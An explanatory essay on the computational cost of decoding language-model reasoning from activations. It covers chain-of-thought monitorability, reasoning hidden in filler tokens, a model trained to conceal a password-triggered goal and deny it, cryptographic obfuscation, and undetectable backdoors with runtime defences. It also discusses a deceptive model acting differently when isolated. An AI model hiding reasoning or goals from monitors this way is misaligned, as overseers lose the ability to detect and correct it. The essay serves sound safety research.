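# Is it computationally feasible to decode a model's reasoning from its activations?

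## What it takes to decode a model's reasoning

A neural network turns an input into an output through arithmetic, and whoever runs it can record every number along the way. But they may still be unable to tell what the network was working out. For example, they may not know whether a language model that recommended a drug considered the patient's allergies or just repeated the most common advice. A decoder is any procedure that turns the recorded numbers into a statement about what the model is computing. Researchers disagree about how much computation a decoder needs. Some think it needs about as much as the model itself used. Others think some networks have no decoder that is feasible to run. A third group disagrees with both and thinks the readings worth having are narrow and take little computation.

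### A network small enough to work by hand

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes neural networks as layers of units. A unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. Each layer takes in the activations of the layer before it, and a forward pass is one run through all the layers from input to output.

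Their textbook works through a network with two inputs, two hidden units (hidden only in the sense that they lie between input and output) and one output unit. The non-linear function keeps a positive total as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. With the textbook's weights filled in, the whole network is three lines:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = max(0, h₁ − 2h₂)

Take both inputs as 1. The first hidden unit gives 2, the second gives 1, and the output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. Here are all four cases:

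| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive or (XOR). Someone has full access to the network if they know its nine weights and biases and every activation, and can rerun and alter it at will.

The hidden units h₁ and h₂ can be interpreted in at least two ways that fit every row of the table. In the first, h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ measures how far that count exceeds one, and the output unit does a subtraction. In the second, h₁ is an OR gate, because it is above zero when at least one input is on, h₂ is an AND gate, and the network computes "OR but not AND". Forcing h₂ to zero when both inputs are on raises the output from 0 to 2, so h₂ must be what normally holds the output down in that case. But both interpretations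 predict this result, so the test doesn't favor either one.

As networks grow, it becomes harder to dismiss competing explanations like these as two phrasings of one fact. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a slightly larger network on XOR, with two hidden layers of three units each, and enumerated every part of it that might compute XOR alone. They found 85 subcircuits (parts of a network that account for a behaviour) that reproduced XOR perfectly, and each allowed on average about 536 different assignments of logic gates to its units. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might carry out their steps. Both algorithms matched the network's internal states perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on those states. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median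 number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000.

These counts depend on the tests an explanation must pass, and stricter tests would presumably rule out many of the explanations. Training one network on several logic gates at once also lowered the counts, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict and steer a network may not care which of its valid explanations is the "real" one. Still, none of their networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, even though all of them were tiny and fully visible.

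Looking at activations by themselves can also mislead. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that do this are likely to find features of the activations, meaning patterns that help explain their statistics, rather than the features the model's own computation uses. In the table above, the hidden pair takes only three values, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). A clustering program would correctly find three clusters, but they would not show what the output unit does with those values.

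A language model makes one forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) describes a single pass as billions of computations and thousands of intermediate vectors, all reduced to that one token.

### Why anyone wants to read the internals

A language model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations. Companies now train their most advanced models to write out a step-by-step chain of thought before answering. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents this in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as a change to the old "black box" problem, in which people could see an AI system's output but not the reasoning behind it. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier systems, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, and *Chain of Thought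 Monitorability* (2025) points out that it can return to earlier layers only through the text. For a given number of tokens, the longest chains of reasoning therefore have to pass through the text, which is a reason to take it seriously. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors that saw only a model's chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers.

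Models can do shorter reasoning without writing it down, so a reader of the transcript would not see it. Baherwani and colleagues told models to answer immediately, with no written reasoning, but first added filler to the context. The filler was either counting numbers or a list of animal names, was the same for every question, and carried no information about the problem. Across 13 frontier models and three synthetic tasks, many models did better with the filler, by up to 13 percentage points. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 could also satisfy a hidden arithmetic constraint on its answers without losing accuracy on its visible task.

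The experiment shows a capability in toy settings, and Baherwani and colleagues do not present it as a way past a real monitor. Extra thinking about the question does not explain all of the gain, because in one multiplication test the benefit survived when they cut the filler off from everything before it. But when they trained probes (small classifiers that read one property from activations) on the model Qwen3-235B, the probes could predict the correct answer better from activations over the animal names used as filler than they could without filler. The activations therefore contained information about the answer that was not in the text.

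Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. The model card for GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. But OpenAI says the evidence comes largely from tests in which evaluators instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes a growing line of work by other developers on latent reasoning, in which a model carries intermediate steps in its activations without writing them down, because this is more efficient.

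The case for reading a model's internals is strongest for deception. In March 2026 the deception team at FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, published *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. The team had trained a model to insert the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions and to deny having any hidden goal. The model kept denying it under aggressive questioning and admitted the goal only when the questioner supplied a password. Someone who read enough of its physics answers might have noticed the habit, but a monitor that reads only text would have no evidence of a goal that had not yet affected any output. FAR.AI hopes that a white-box monitor, which also reads activations or weights, could find such a goal. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern models while they run, classes white-box monitoring as still at the research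 stage and found no vendor that offers it through the interfaces customers use.

### Four tasks called decoding

Much of the disagreement about cost comes from people using one word for different jobs. The tiny XOR network is enough to separate them.

*Recovering the input* means inferring it from the activations. In the table, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) both produce the hidden pair (1, 0). Jurafsky and Martin use this merging to explain why the hidden layer makes the problem easy for the output unit. Because of the merging, no decoder can tell from the hidden layer alone which of the two inputs came in, however much computing power it has. A monitor seldom needs to recover the input, because it already has the prompt.

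*Predicting the output* never takes more computation than a forward pass, since one can always finish the run and read the output. The essay *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that there is generally no shortcut for a complex agent, and that the most efficient way to predict its behaviour in an environment is to run it there.

*Describing the algorithm* is the most ambitious task, and the one Méloux and colleagues tested. A complete and correct description would also answer most other questions about the network. But it might be enormous, and their counts suggest that other descriptions might fit equally well.

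*Testing for one property* means answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether both inputs are on. In the XOR network, h₂ is enough to answer that question, and the counter and the logician agree on the answer even though they disagree about what h₂ is. The test takes a single comparison, far less computation than a forward pass.

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is about to do harm. They argue that for most practical purposes, nobody has to show that the observed reasoning matches the model's whole internal process. On their definition, monitorability depends on the monitor as much as on the model. If a model reasons honestly in French and the monitor can't read French, that monitor can't monitor the model, even though the reasoning contains all the necessary information.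 A commenter on the essay *The limited upside of interpretability* makes a similar point about AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone with a rough idea of how it works can predict that it will win. The essay's main argument concerns fine-grained prediction and, as far as I can tell, doesn't answer this point, though the essay does allow that coarse models can robustly predict some things within a limited scope.

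Building a property test requires someone to supply the right answers, and for deception people may not have them. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and contains a model that predicts what the security camera will show after any given plan. Some plans tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe when a thief has it. To predict the footage correctly, the model must represent the tampering. Suppose its developers add a reporter, a component that reads the model's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and train it only on cases simple enough for people to judge. Training could equally produce a direct translator, which turns what the model represents into human terms, or a human simulator,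 which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. If the human judges made no mistakes, both give the same answers on every training case, so their scores cannot distinguish them. Their answers differ when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is the case the developers built the reporter for.

### Two claims about the cost

One claim is that decoding can take about as much computation as the forward pass itself. If that is true and every answer needs decoding, the bill for running a model roughly doubles. For a model a hundred times larger, both parts of the bill would be a hundred times higher, so decoding would still roughly double the total. A company could pay this, though it might refuse or decode only a sample of its traffic.

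The infeasibility claim is that for some networks, no polynomial-time decoder succeeds. As those networks grow, the computation needed to decode them eventually exceeds any available amount, so a monitor that depends on decoding them can't be run. Evidence that decoding takes as much computation as running the network does little to support this claim. It can even count against it, because a decoder that needs only as much computation as a second forward pass is feasible. The infeasibility claim also can't apply to predicting what a network will do on a given input, since finishing the run always reveals the output. It has to be about something harder, such as describing the network's algorithm or finding out whether *any* input would make the model misbehave.

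The claim rests on ideas from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm runs in **polynomial time** if its number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input size, up to a constant factor. For example, checking whether any two wedding guests share a birthday by comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 guests and 19,900 for 200, so doubling the guests about quadruples the work. In an exponential algorithm where each new guest doubles the work, 100 guests would require about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine running a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. Polynomial time is only a rough proxy for feasibility, since a running time of n⁵⁰ would be hopeless in practice. It also describes how a method scales across networks of every size, so a theorem about it does not directly establish how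 much computation it would take to decode one particular model.

**P** is the class of yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers. For example, suppose certain pairs of guests refuse to share a table, and the host wants to know whether two tables of unlimited size are enough. The host can seat one guest at the first table, everyone that guest refuses to sit with at the second, everyone those guests refuse to sit with at the first, and so on. This quickly leads to either a valid seating or an unavoidable clash, so the question is in P.

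**NP** is the class of questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. If the host has a third table, we can easily check a proposed seating plan by going down the list of feuds and seeing whether each pair is apart, but finding a plan is difficult. The three-table question is **NP-hard**, meaning that a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP). If they are right, a proof that a decoding task is NP-hard also proves that it is intractable.

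NP-hardness concerns the **worst case**. A host seating an ordinary family at three tables has only a few feuds to work around, so almost any sensible method will work. If nearly everybody hates nearly everybody, the host quickly finds four people who all refuse to sit with one another, which proves that three tables aren't enough. The hard guest lists lie in between, and a host might never encounter one. Difficulty on typical instances, called **average-case** difficulty, can't be inferred from a worst-case theorem. NP-hardness therefore leaves open whether decoding is hard for the networks that training produces.

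Cryptography relies on problems that are hard in nearly all cases. It assumes the existence of **one-way functions**, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert, even for typical inputs. For example, a well-run website stores each password only in scrambled form. When a customer logs in, the site scrambles what they typed and compares the results. A thief who copies the file cannot feasibly recover a well-chosen password from its scrambled form. The assumption that one-way functions exist is stronger than P ≠ NP. A neural network can compute such a function too, because a forward pass is ordinary arithmetic. A network could therefore behave well unless its prompt contains a certain password, with the scrambled form of that password stored in its weights. An inspector with full access could see the scrambled form and the comparison, but could not feasibly find the prompt that triggers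 the bad behavior. A monitor that watches the comparison would detect the match when someone enters the password. Obfuscation aims to hide the comparison as well, by rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can feasibly extract its workings.

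## The view that decoding costs as much as running the model

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter Park argues that the quickest way to predict an advanced AI agent in a complex environment is usually to run it, and that its internal data would give us no shortcut even if we could specify the whole environment beforehand. His reason is that such an agent keeps running into situations that nobody listed in advance, and its own actions create new ones. Using a comparison borrowed from a group of ecologists, he argues that advanced AI systems will be more like a forest than like the Earth's orbit. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be millions of years from now without waiting for it to get there, but ecologists may be able to predict only a forest's overall mix of trees, not which tree will fill a particular gap in the canopy.

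Park cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate model of the brain, as a warning. Park thinks it failed because there is no computational shortcut to decoding brains either. A commenter who had worked in neuroscience thought mismanagement and hype could explain the failure just as well, and I don't see how one project could settle the question.

### Systems with no shortcut

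Park relies on a property called **computational irreducibility**. The physicist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea while studying cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. A system is irreducible if the only way to learn its state after a million steps is to work through all million steps.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) explains why this definition is hard to make precise. Suppose a program computes a slightly altered copy of each state and corrects the alteration at the end. It breaks the definition because it never passes through the system's real states, but it isn't a useful shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye give a definition that allows for such programs, and they prove that nothing can compute the later states of an irreducible system faster than a simulation can.

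They also show that no general method can greatly speed up a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Given more time, computers can solve strictly more problems. For example, some functions can be computed in about n² log² n steps but not in n² steps. A method that greatly sped up the universal machine would speed up every program it runs, including programs that provably can't go faster. The speedup can be at most a factor of about log² n.

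But these results concern whole families of computations as n grows without limit. For any single finite computation, Zwirn and Delahaye note, the fastest program is always one that just prints the answer. Irreducibility therefore doesn't establish the minimum computation needed to predict what one particular network does on one particular prompt. A trained network may also use more computation than its outputs require. A standard language model uses about as much computation to finish a famous proverb as to produce the last digit of a hard multiplication, though a much smaller model could finish the proverb.

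*What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (Wolfram, 2024) applied the idea to neural networks. Wolfram built grids in which each cell follows one of two simple rules, then changed the choice of rule at random and kept any change that didn't make the result worse. One goal was a pattern that survived for exactly 50 steps. A person could achieve this by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place. The random search usually found a tangled pattern that happened to last 50 steps, with no identifiable mechanism. Wolfram concludes that we can't expect a "general narrative explanation" of what a machine learning system does.

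The grids show that training can find a messy solution even when a tidy one exists. But Wolfram judges the grids irreducible mostly by how complicated they look, and doesn't prove that they are irreducible.

### What a circuit evaluator must do

Complexity theory offers a more formal version of Park's argument. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates. The circuit value problem is to determine whether a chosen output of a circuit is true, given the circuit and its inputs. Richard Ladner proved that this problem is **P-complete**, which means that it is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a simple procedure. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995) explain the intuition in *Limits to Parallel Computation*. Computers are made of logic gates, so we can unroll any polynomial-time computation into a circuit. A general shortcut for evaluating circuits would therefore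 give us a shortcut for every problem in P.

The shortcut at issue is parallel computation. With about n² processors, a computer can sort n items in about log n steps, because the processors can compare every pair at once. Researchers don't expect a similar speedup for P-complete problems. Greenlaw and his co-authors report that the best general methods reduce T steps to about T/log T or √T, depending on the type of machine, and even that takes an exponential number of processors.

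In an 80-layer network, the 60 layers after layer 20 are a circuit whose inputs are the activations at layer 20. A decoder that predicts the output from those activations, for any weights we give it, has to evaluate that circuit. If there is no general shortcut, it needs as much computation as running those 60 layers, and it would need more if it read an earlier layer. It never needs more computation than running the remaining layers, because it can always evaluate the circuit's gates in order.

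This argument is weaker for a single forward pass than it seems, because P-completeness gives no reason to think that a single pass is inherently sequential. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier proof that one pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers is a shallow circuit. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper, and parallel computers handle shallow circuits well. The pass still takes a great deal of total work, which P-completeness doesn't measure.

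The argument applies better to long runs. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that a transformer of fixed depth can simulate any circuit of size T if it writes T steps of chain of thought. To test how much depends on those steps, He and colleagues trained small transformers to combine up to 128 rearrangements of five objects into one. Theory predicts that shallow circuits do no better than guessing on this task. Models that wrote down the running result solved it at every length, but when the researchers erased the written steps, accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60).

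So the long computations that best fit the irreducibility argument also pass through text, where a monitor can follow them as they happen. He and colleagues prove that once the chain is finished, one shallow computation can get the answer from it. However, their theorems don't require the text to be honest, or even readable by people. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses circuit depth to measure how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing anything down. It suggests that written reasoning may be more transparent when there is less depth between tokens.

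Most researchers expect that P-complete problems lack fast parallel solutions, but nobody has proved it. More exact claims about running times often depend on stronger conjectures, which can turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow any method for solving certain logic puzzles must be, and published the proof along with a version for the proof checker Lean. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this doesn't show that P equals NP. But it is a good reason not to base an exact estimate of how much computation decoding takes on a conjecture of this kind.

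### Information that takes work to use

It is tempting to think that decoding is hard because the activations are missing something. They usually aren't. Let X be the prompt, A the activations and Y a fact we want to know, such as whether the prompt asks for help with a crime. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces our uncertainty about Y. For fixed weights, the activations are a function of the prompt, and the **data-processing inequality** gives

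I(A; Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

The activations therefore contain no information about Y that wasn't already in the prompt. If Y is a fact about the model, such as a hidden goal, we should count the weights as part of X. Reading activations is still useful because some facts take less computation to extract from them than from the prompt. Mutual information can't measure this difference, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

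Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix this by limiting the observer. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. A rule f takes in x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. Its penalty is −log f[x](y), which is small when it gave the true answer a high probability. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in V can achieve:

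H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

The usable information is the amount by which seeing X lowers that penalty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Here ∅ means the observer sees nothing. V must also let the observer ignore X, so that seeing X never makes predictions worse. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals mutual information.

Suppose Y is the correct answer for the XOR network from the previous section, all four inputs are equally likely, and the observer can use only linear classifiers, which turn a weighted sum of their inputs into a probability. With no input, the best prediction is 50%, which gives an average penalty of one bit. No linear classifier can lower that penalty using x₁ and x₂, so they contain zero usable information. But the hidden units contain one bit of usable information. The sum h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 when the answer is 1 and 0 when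 the answer is 0, so a linear classifier can give the correct answer a probability as close to 1 as we want. The mutual information with Y is one bit for both the inputs and the hidden units.

So computation can create usable information, though it can never create mutual information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but an observer who can only do ordinary language processing learns almost nothing from the encrypted version.

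The amount of computation a decoder needs depends on what the model has already computed and how it encoded the result. If the network hasn't computed a fact by the layer the decoder reads, the decoder has to compute it, and may end up repeating the later layers' computation. If the network has computed the fact and encoded it simply, a few thousand operations may be enough. A network could also compute a fact but encode it in a form that is hard to decode. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of total information but very little usable information.

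### Recovering the prompt by rerunning the model

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer language model, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, so almost nothing about the prompt is lost. A function that gives different outputs for different inputs is called **injective**.

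Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. The transformer's components are real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct weights that separate the prompts, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and they show that ordinary training doesn't move the weights into it. The XOR network does merge two of its inputs, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its weights were set by hand and its non-linear function has a sharp corner.

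They also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no exact collisions either, but the separation between prompts could shrink substantially with long contexts or when the model's numbers were stored at very low precision. The result also depends on the inputs being real text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers aren't invertible when the inputs can be arbitrary vectors.

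Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SipIt, which recovers a prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. SipIt starts with the first token and tries candidates from the vocabulary, running the model on each until one reproduces the recorded activation. It keeps that token and moves to the next position. This works because the activation at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it.

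SipIt recovers a prompt one token at a time, so it needs at most about a million trials to find a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, even though the model's 50,257-token vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ of them. It also uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried candidates in random order. On Llama-3.1-8B, it tried roughly 270 candidates for each token, or about 0.21% of the vocabulary.

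SipIt decodes by rerunning the model. It guesses an input, runs the model up to the chosen layer and checks whether the activations match, without ever interpreting them. It can take hundreds of partial forward passes to recover a token that the model processed in one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. If only the final activation is available, the answer is still unique, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

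The result matters a lot for privacy. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) argues that a company that stores these activations is handling a functionally lossless copy of the user's text. The result matters less for a monitor, which already has the prompt and is used to find out how the model interpreted it. But the theorem does imply that when a probe fails to find a fact about the prompt, the activations still contain that information.

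### What different decoders cost

Consider a language model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and activations that are 8,192 numbers wide. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. (This leaves out the cost of comparing tokens with one another, which matters for long prompts.)

A linear probe multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about 16,000 operations. A verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in words, needs far more computation. If it is as large as the model it decodes and we count each word as one token, a 100-word description takes about 100 forward passes. Describing the activations at each of the 80 layers separately takes about 8,000 forward passes.

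| Decoder, applied at one token | Operations | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at one layer | 1.6 × 10⁴ | about 1/8,500,000 |
| Linear probes at all 80 layers | 1.3 × 10⁶ | about 1/107,000 |
| Finishing the run from layer 20 | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 0.75 |
| Running the model again | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| Verbalizer, 100 words on one activation | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 100 |
| Verbalizer, 100 words on each of 80 layers | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 8,000 |

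The compute needed for decoding varies by a factor of about 70 billion across the decoders here, so it can't always match the compute needed to run the model. It is about the same for a decoder that predicts the exact output from an early layer, far less for a probe, and far more for a verbalizer that describes everything.

These decoders also give very different amounts of information. A probe can be used to answer only one question, and training it requires running the model on many labelled examples. A verbalizer can produce descriptions of things that nobody thought to ask about.

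Even the verbalizer is affordable if a company uses it selectively. Describing one activation for every 100 tokens would roughly double the company's computing bill, as would describing all 80 layers at one token in every 8,000. Describing every layer at every token would multiply the bill by about 8,000, which no company would pay for ordinary traffic. But that is still a fixed multiple of the cost of running the model, so it doesn't support the claim that decoding is infeasible.

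### Predicting that AlphaZero wins

Park's argument is persuasive largely because it imagines someone who must predict what a system will do before it runs. A monitor usually has an easier task because it reads activations the model has already computed, so it doesn't have to repeat that computation. If it needs the model's answer, it can let the forward pass finish and check the answer before releasing it.

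When we do need to predict a model's behaviour in advance, we often don't need the details. In the AlphaZero example from the previous section, predicting every move would probably take about as much computation as running the program, because anyone who could do it could play as well as AlphaZero does. But if you looked inside and found that it searches through possible continuations and gives high scores to positions where it is clearly winning, you could make an educated guess, without running it, that it will beat you. The commenter who gave this example on Park's essay suggested a version for safety, in which researchers might find that a model computes whether it is still in a training sandbox, and that its behaviour changes drastically when they alter the result.

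Park agreed that researchers might extract such facts with little computation if they were extremely lucky, but expected them to find useful facts slowly in practice. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can simulate a human brain, yet we predict people quite well from their goals and habits. Park agreed, but replied that predictions made from a model's internals might not hold in an unfamiliar environment. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the reliability of predictions, which more computation wouldn't necessarily improve.

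Cellular automata provide some evidence on whether irreducible systems allow coarse predictions. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld took the 256 simplest automata and looked for simpler rules that would correctly describe groups of cells. They succeeded for 240 of them. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. But if you divide its cells into groups of three and call a group "full" when all three are 1, a group is full three steps later only if it and both its neighbours are full now. You can therefore predict whether a group will be full after 300 steps, without running them, by checking whether it and the 100 groups on each side are full at the start.

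But some of the coarse descriptions are useless. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld regard as proven irreducible, and the simple description they found for it concerns the pattern 01010. Rule 110 never generates this pattern, so you can always predict its absence after the first step. You can't use this to predict anything else the automaton does. Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains "pockets" of reducibility, and says the question is whether they correspond to things we care about.

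AlphaZero is an unusually favorable case because its designers trained it to win, and the rules of chess define winning exactly. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of deception, and a model's internals may not represent it in any simple way. The AlphaZero example shows that we can predict something about a system with little compute even when we can't predict its moves, but researchers still have to find a way to do this for each property they want to monitor.

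Park's argument is strongest for detailed predictions about an agent that will act for a long time in a world nobody can fully specify. Running the agent may well be the most efficient way to find out what it does. But as the commenter who raised AlphaZero objected, you can't use this method to check whether a model is deceptive without giving it a chance to act on the deception. Park's answer is to run such models in isolation, as virologists study dangerous pathogens. That only works if the model behaves the same way in isolation as it would outside, and a deceptive model that can tell the difference has a reason to behave differently.

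## The view that some computations cannot be decoded in feasible time

If cryptographers' assumptions about obfuscation hold, some neural networks have no feasible decoder. Obfuscation, which cryptographers have studied for 25 years, aims to hide a program's workings even from someone who can examine every step, and a neural network can carry out an obfuscated program. This matters for detecting a model that behaves well in isolation and badly outside it, because such a model may differ from an honest one on only a tiny fraction of inputs. An inspector reading the weights might find the hidden behaviour without waiting for the input that sets it off, but obfuscation could prevent this.

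### Programs that hide their own workings

Software companies have long scrambled the logic of programs such as games to stop customers from modifying them. Because people regularly break this scrambling, *Obfuscation* (2026), an introduction to the subject, compares it to the Caesar cipher. Cryptographers want obfuscation with a proof of security.

The strongest form of obfuscation would ensure that anything you could learn from a program's code, you could also learn by running the program on chosen inputs and reading the outputs. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can do this for every program. Someone who has the code can give it to the program as input, which someone limited to queries can't do, and some specially written programs reveal a secret in response. So full access sometimes reveals more than any number of queries, though the proof doesn't show that it helps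 much with an ordinary network.

Researchers then turned to a weaker goal called **indistinguishability obfuscation**. The obfuscator rewrites one of two programs that are the same size and give the same output on every input. The obfuscation is secure if no polynomial-time method can identify which program was rewritten more than negligibly better than random guessing.

The XOR network from the first section had two interpretations, one that counts inputs and one that computes "OR but not AND". Suppose two engineers each write a program, one using the first algorithm and the other using the second, and both programs are then obfuscated. An inspector with full access to one of the obfuscated programs can't feasibly tell which engineer wrote it. A decoder that reliably named the engineer's algorithm would tell the two apart, so no polynomial-time decoder can do that. A decoder could still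 describe, step by step, the long computation that the obfuscated program runs on scrambled values. This is arguably the only algorithm the program now follows, but the description wouldn't show which one the engineer had in mind.

For almost twenty years nobody knew whether such an obfuscator could exist. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one in 2021. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumptions behind their construction as well studied. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection of the weights will reveal.

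### A game between an attacker and a defender

Goldwasser's theorem concerns an inspector who has to judge a model without being given a particular input. A monitor that runs alongside the model has an easier task, because it has access to each input and only has to detect whether that input is a trigger. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), points out that the 2022 paper containing Goldwasser's theorem also gives a runtime defence. This defence averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, and it works if the model is smooth enough. Christiano and colleagues at ARC developed a more general theory of detection at runtime.

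Their theory takes the form of a game. It involves a class F of functions that answer yes or no, for example all the networks of a certain size. (A model with longer outputs fits if we read its output one bit at a time.)

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of the inputs drawn from D.
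4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender gets a complete description of the function, so it can compute every intermediate value, rerun the function and alter it. The defender can also draw as many ordinary inputs from D as time allows, but never gets both f and f*. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

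For example, suppose a bank buys a network that approves or refuses loans, and the bank's auditor sees it approve an application. The auditor wants to know whether an honest version of the network would have refused. Finishing the run doesn't answer that question, though it would be enough to predict the output.

The random trigger in step 2 helps the defender, whose task would be hopeless without it. If two functions differ on a single input, each is a backdoored copy of the other, and nothing about either one marks it as the original. Drawing the trigger at random after the attacker has committed to f breaks this symmetry. But a deceptive model would misbehave when it found evidence that training was over, rather than on a random input. A defence that wins the game may therefore fail against a deceptive model, and ARC acknowledges this flaw in the analogy. The flaw doesn't weaken the negative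 results in the same way, because in those the defender loses even with a random trigger.

### What a defender with unlimited computing power can do

For a defender with no limits on computation, the answer depends on the **VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension** of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, it contains a function that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, linear classifiers on two binary variables have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label any three corners of a square in all eight ways, but no straight line produces XOR on all four corners.

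On a shattered set, a function's answer to one input puts no constraint on its answers to the others. A function with one altered answer then looks as natural as any other, and the defender has nothing to notice. Christiano and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only obstacle. Write d for the VC dimension. No defender can win with probability above

max(1/2, 1 − ½(d − 1)ε),

and one particular method always wins with probability at least

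max(1/2, 1 − 15dε).

So the defender wins almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d. For a class with d = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the defender's best possible win rate is between 98.5% and 99.95%.

The winning method uses only the function's inputs and outputs. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from those examples and runs it on the suspicious input. If the backdoor is rare, the examples probably don't include any altered answers, so the new function learns only the original behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if the majority answer differs from the suspect function's output.

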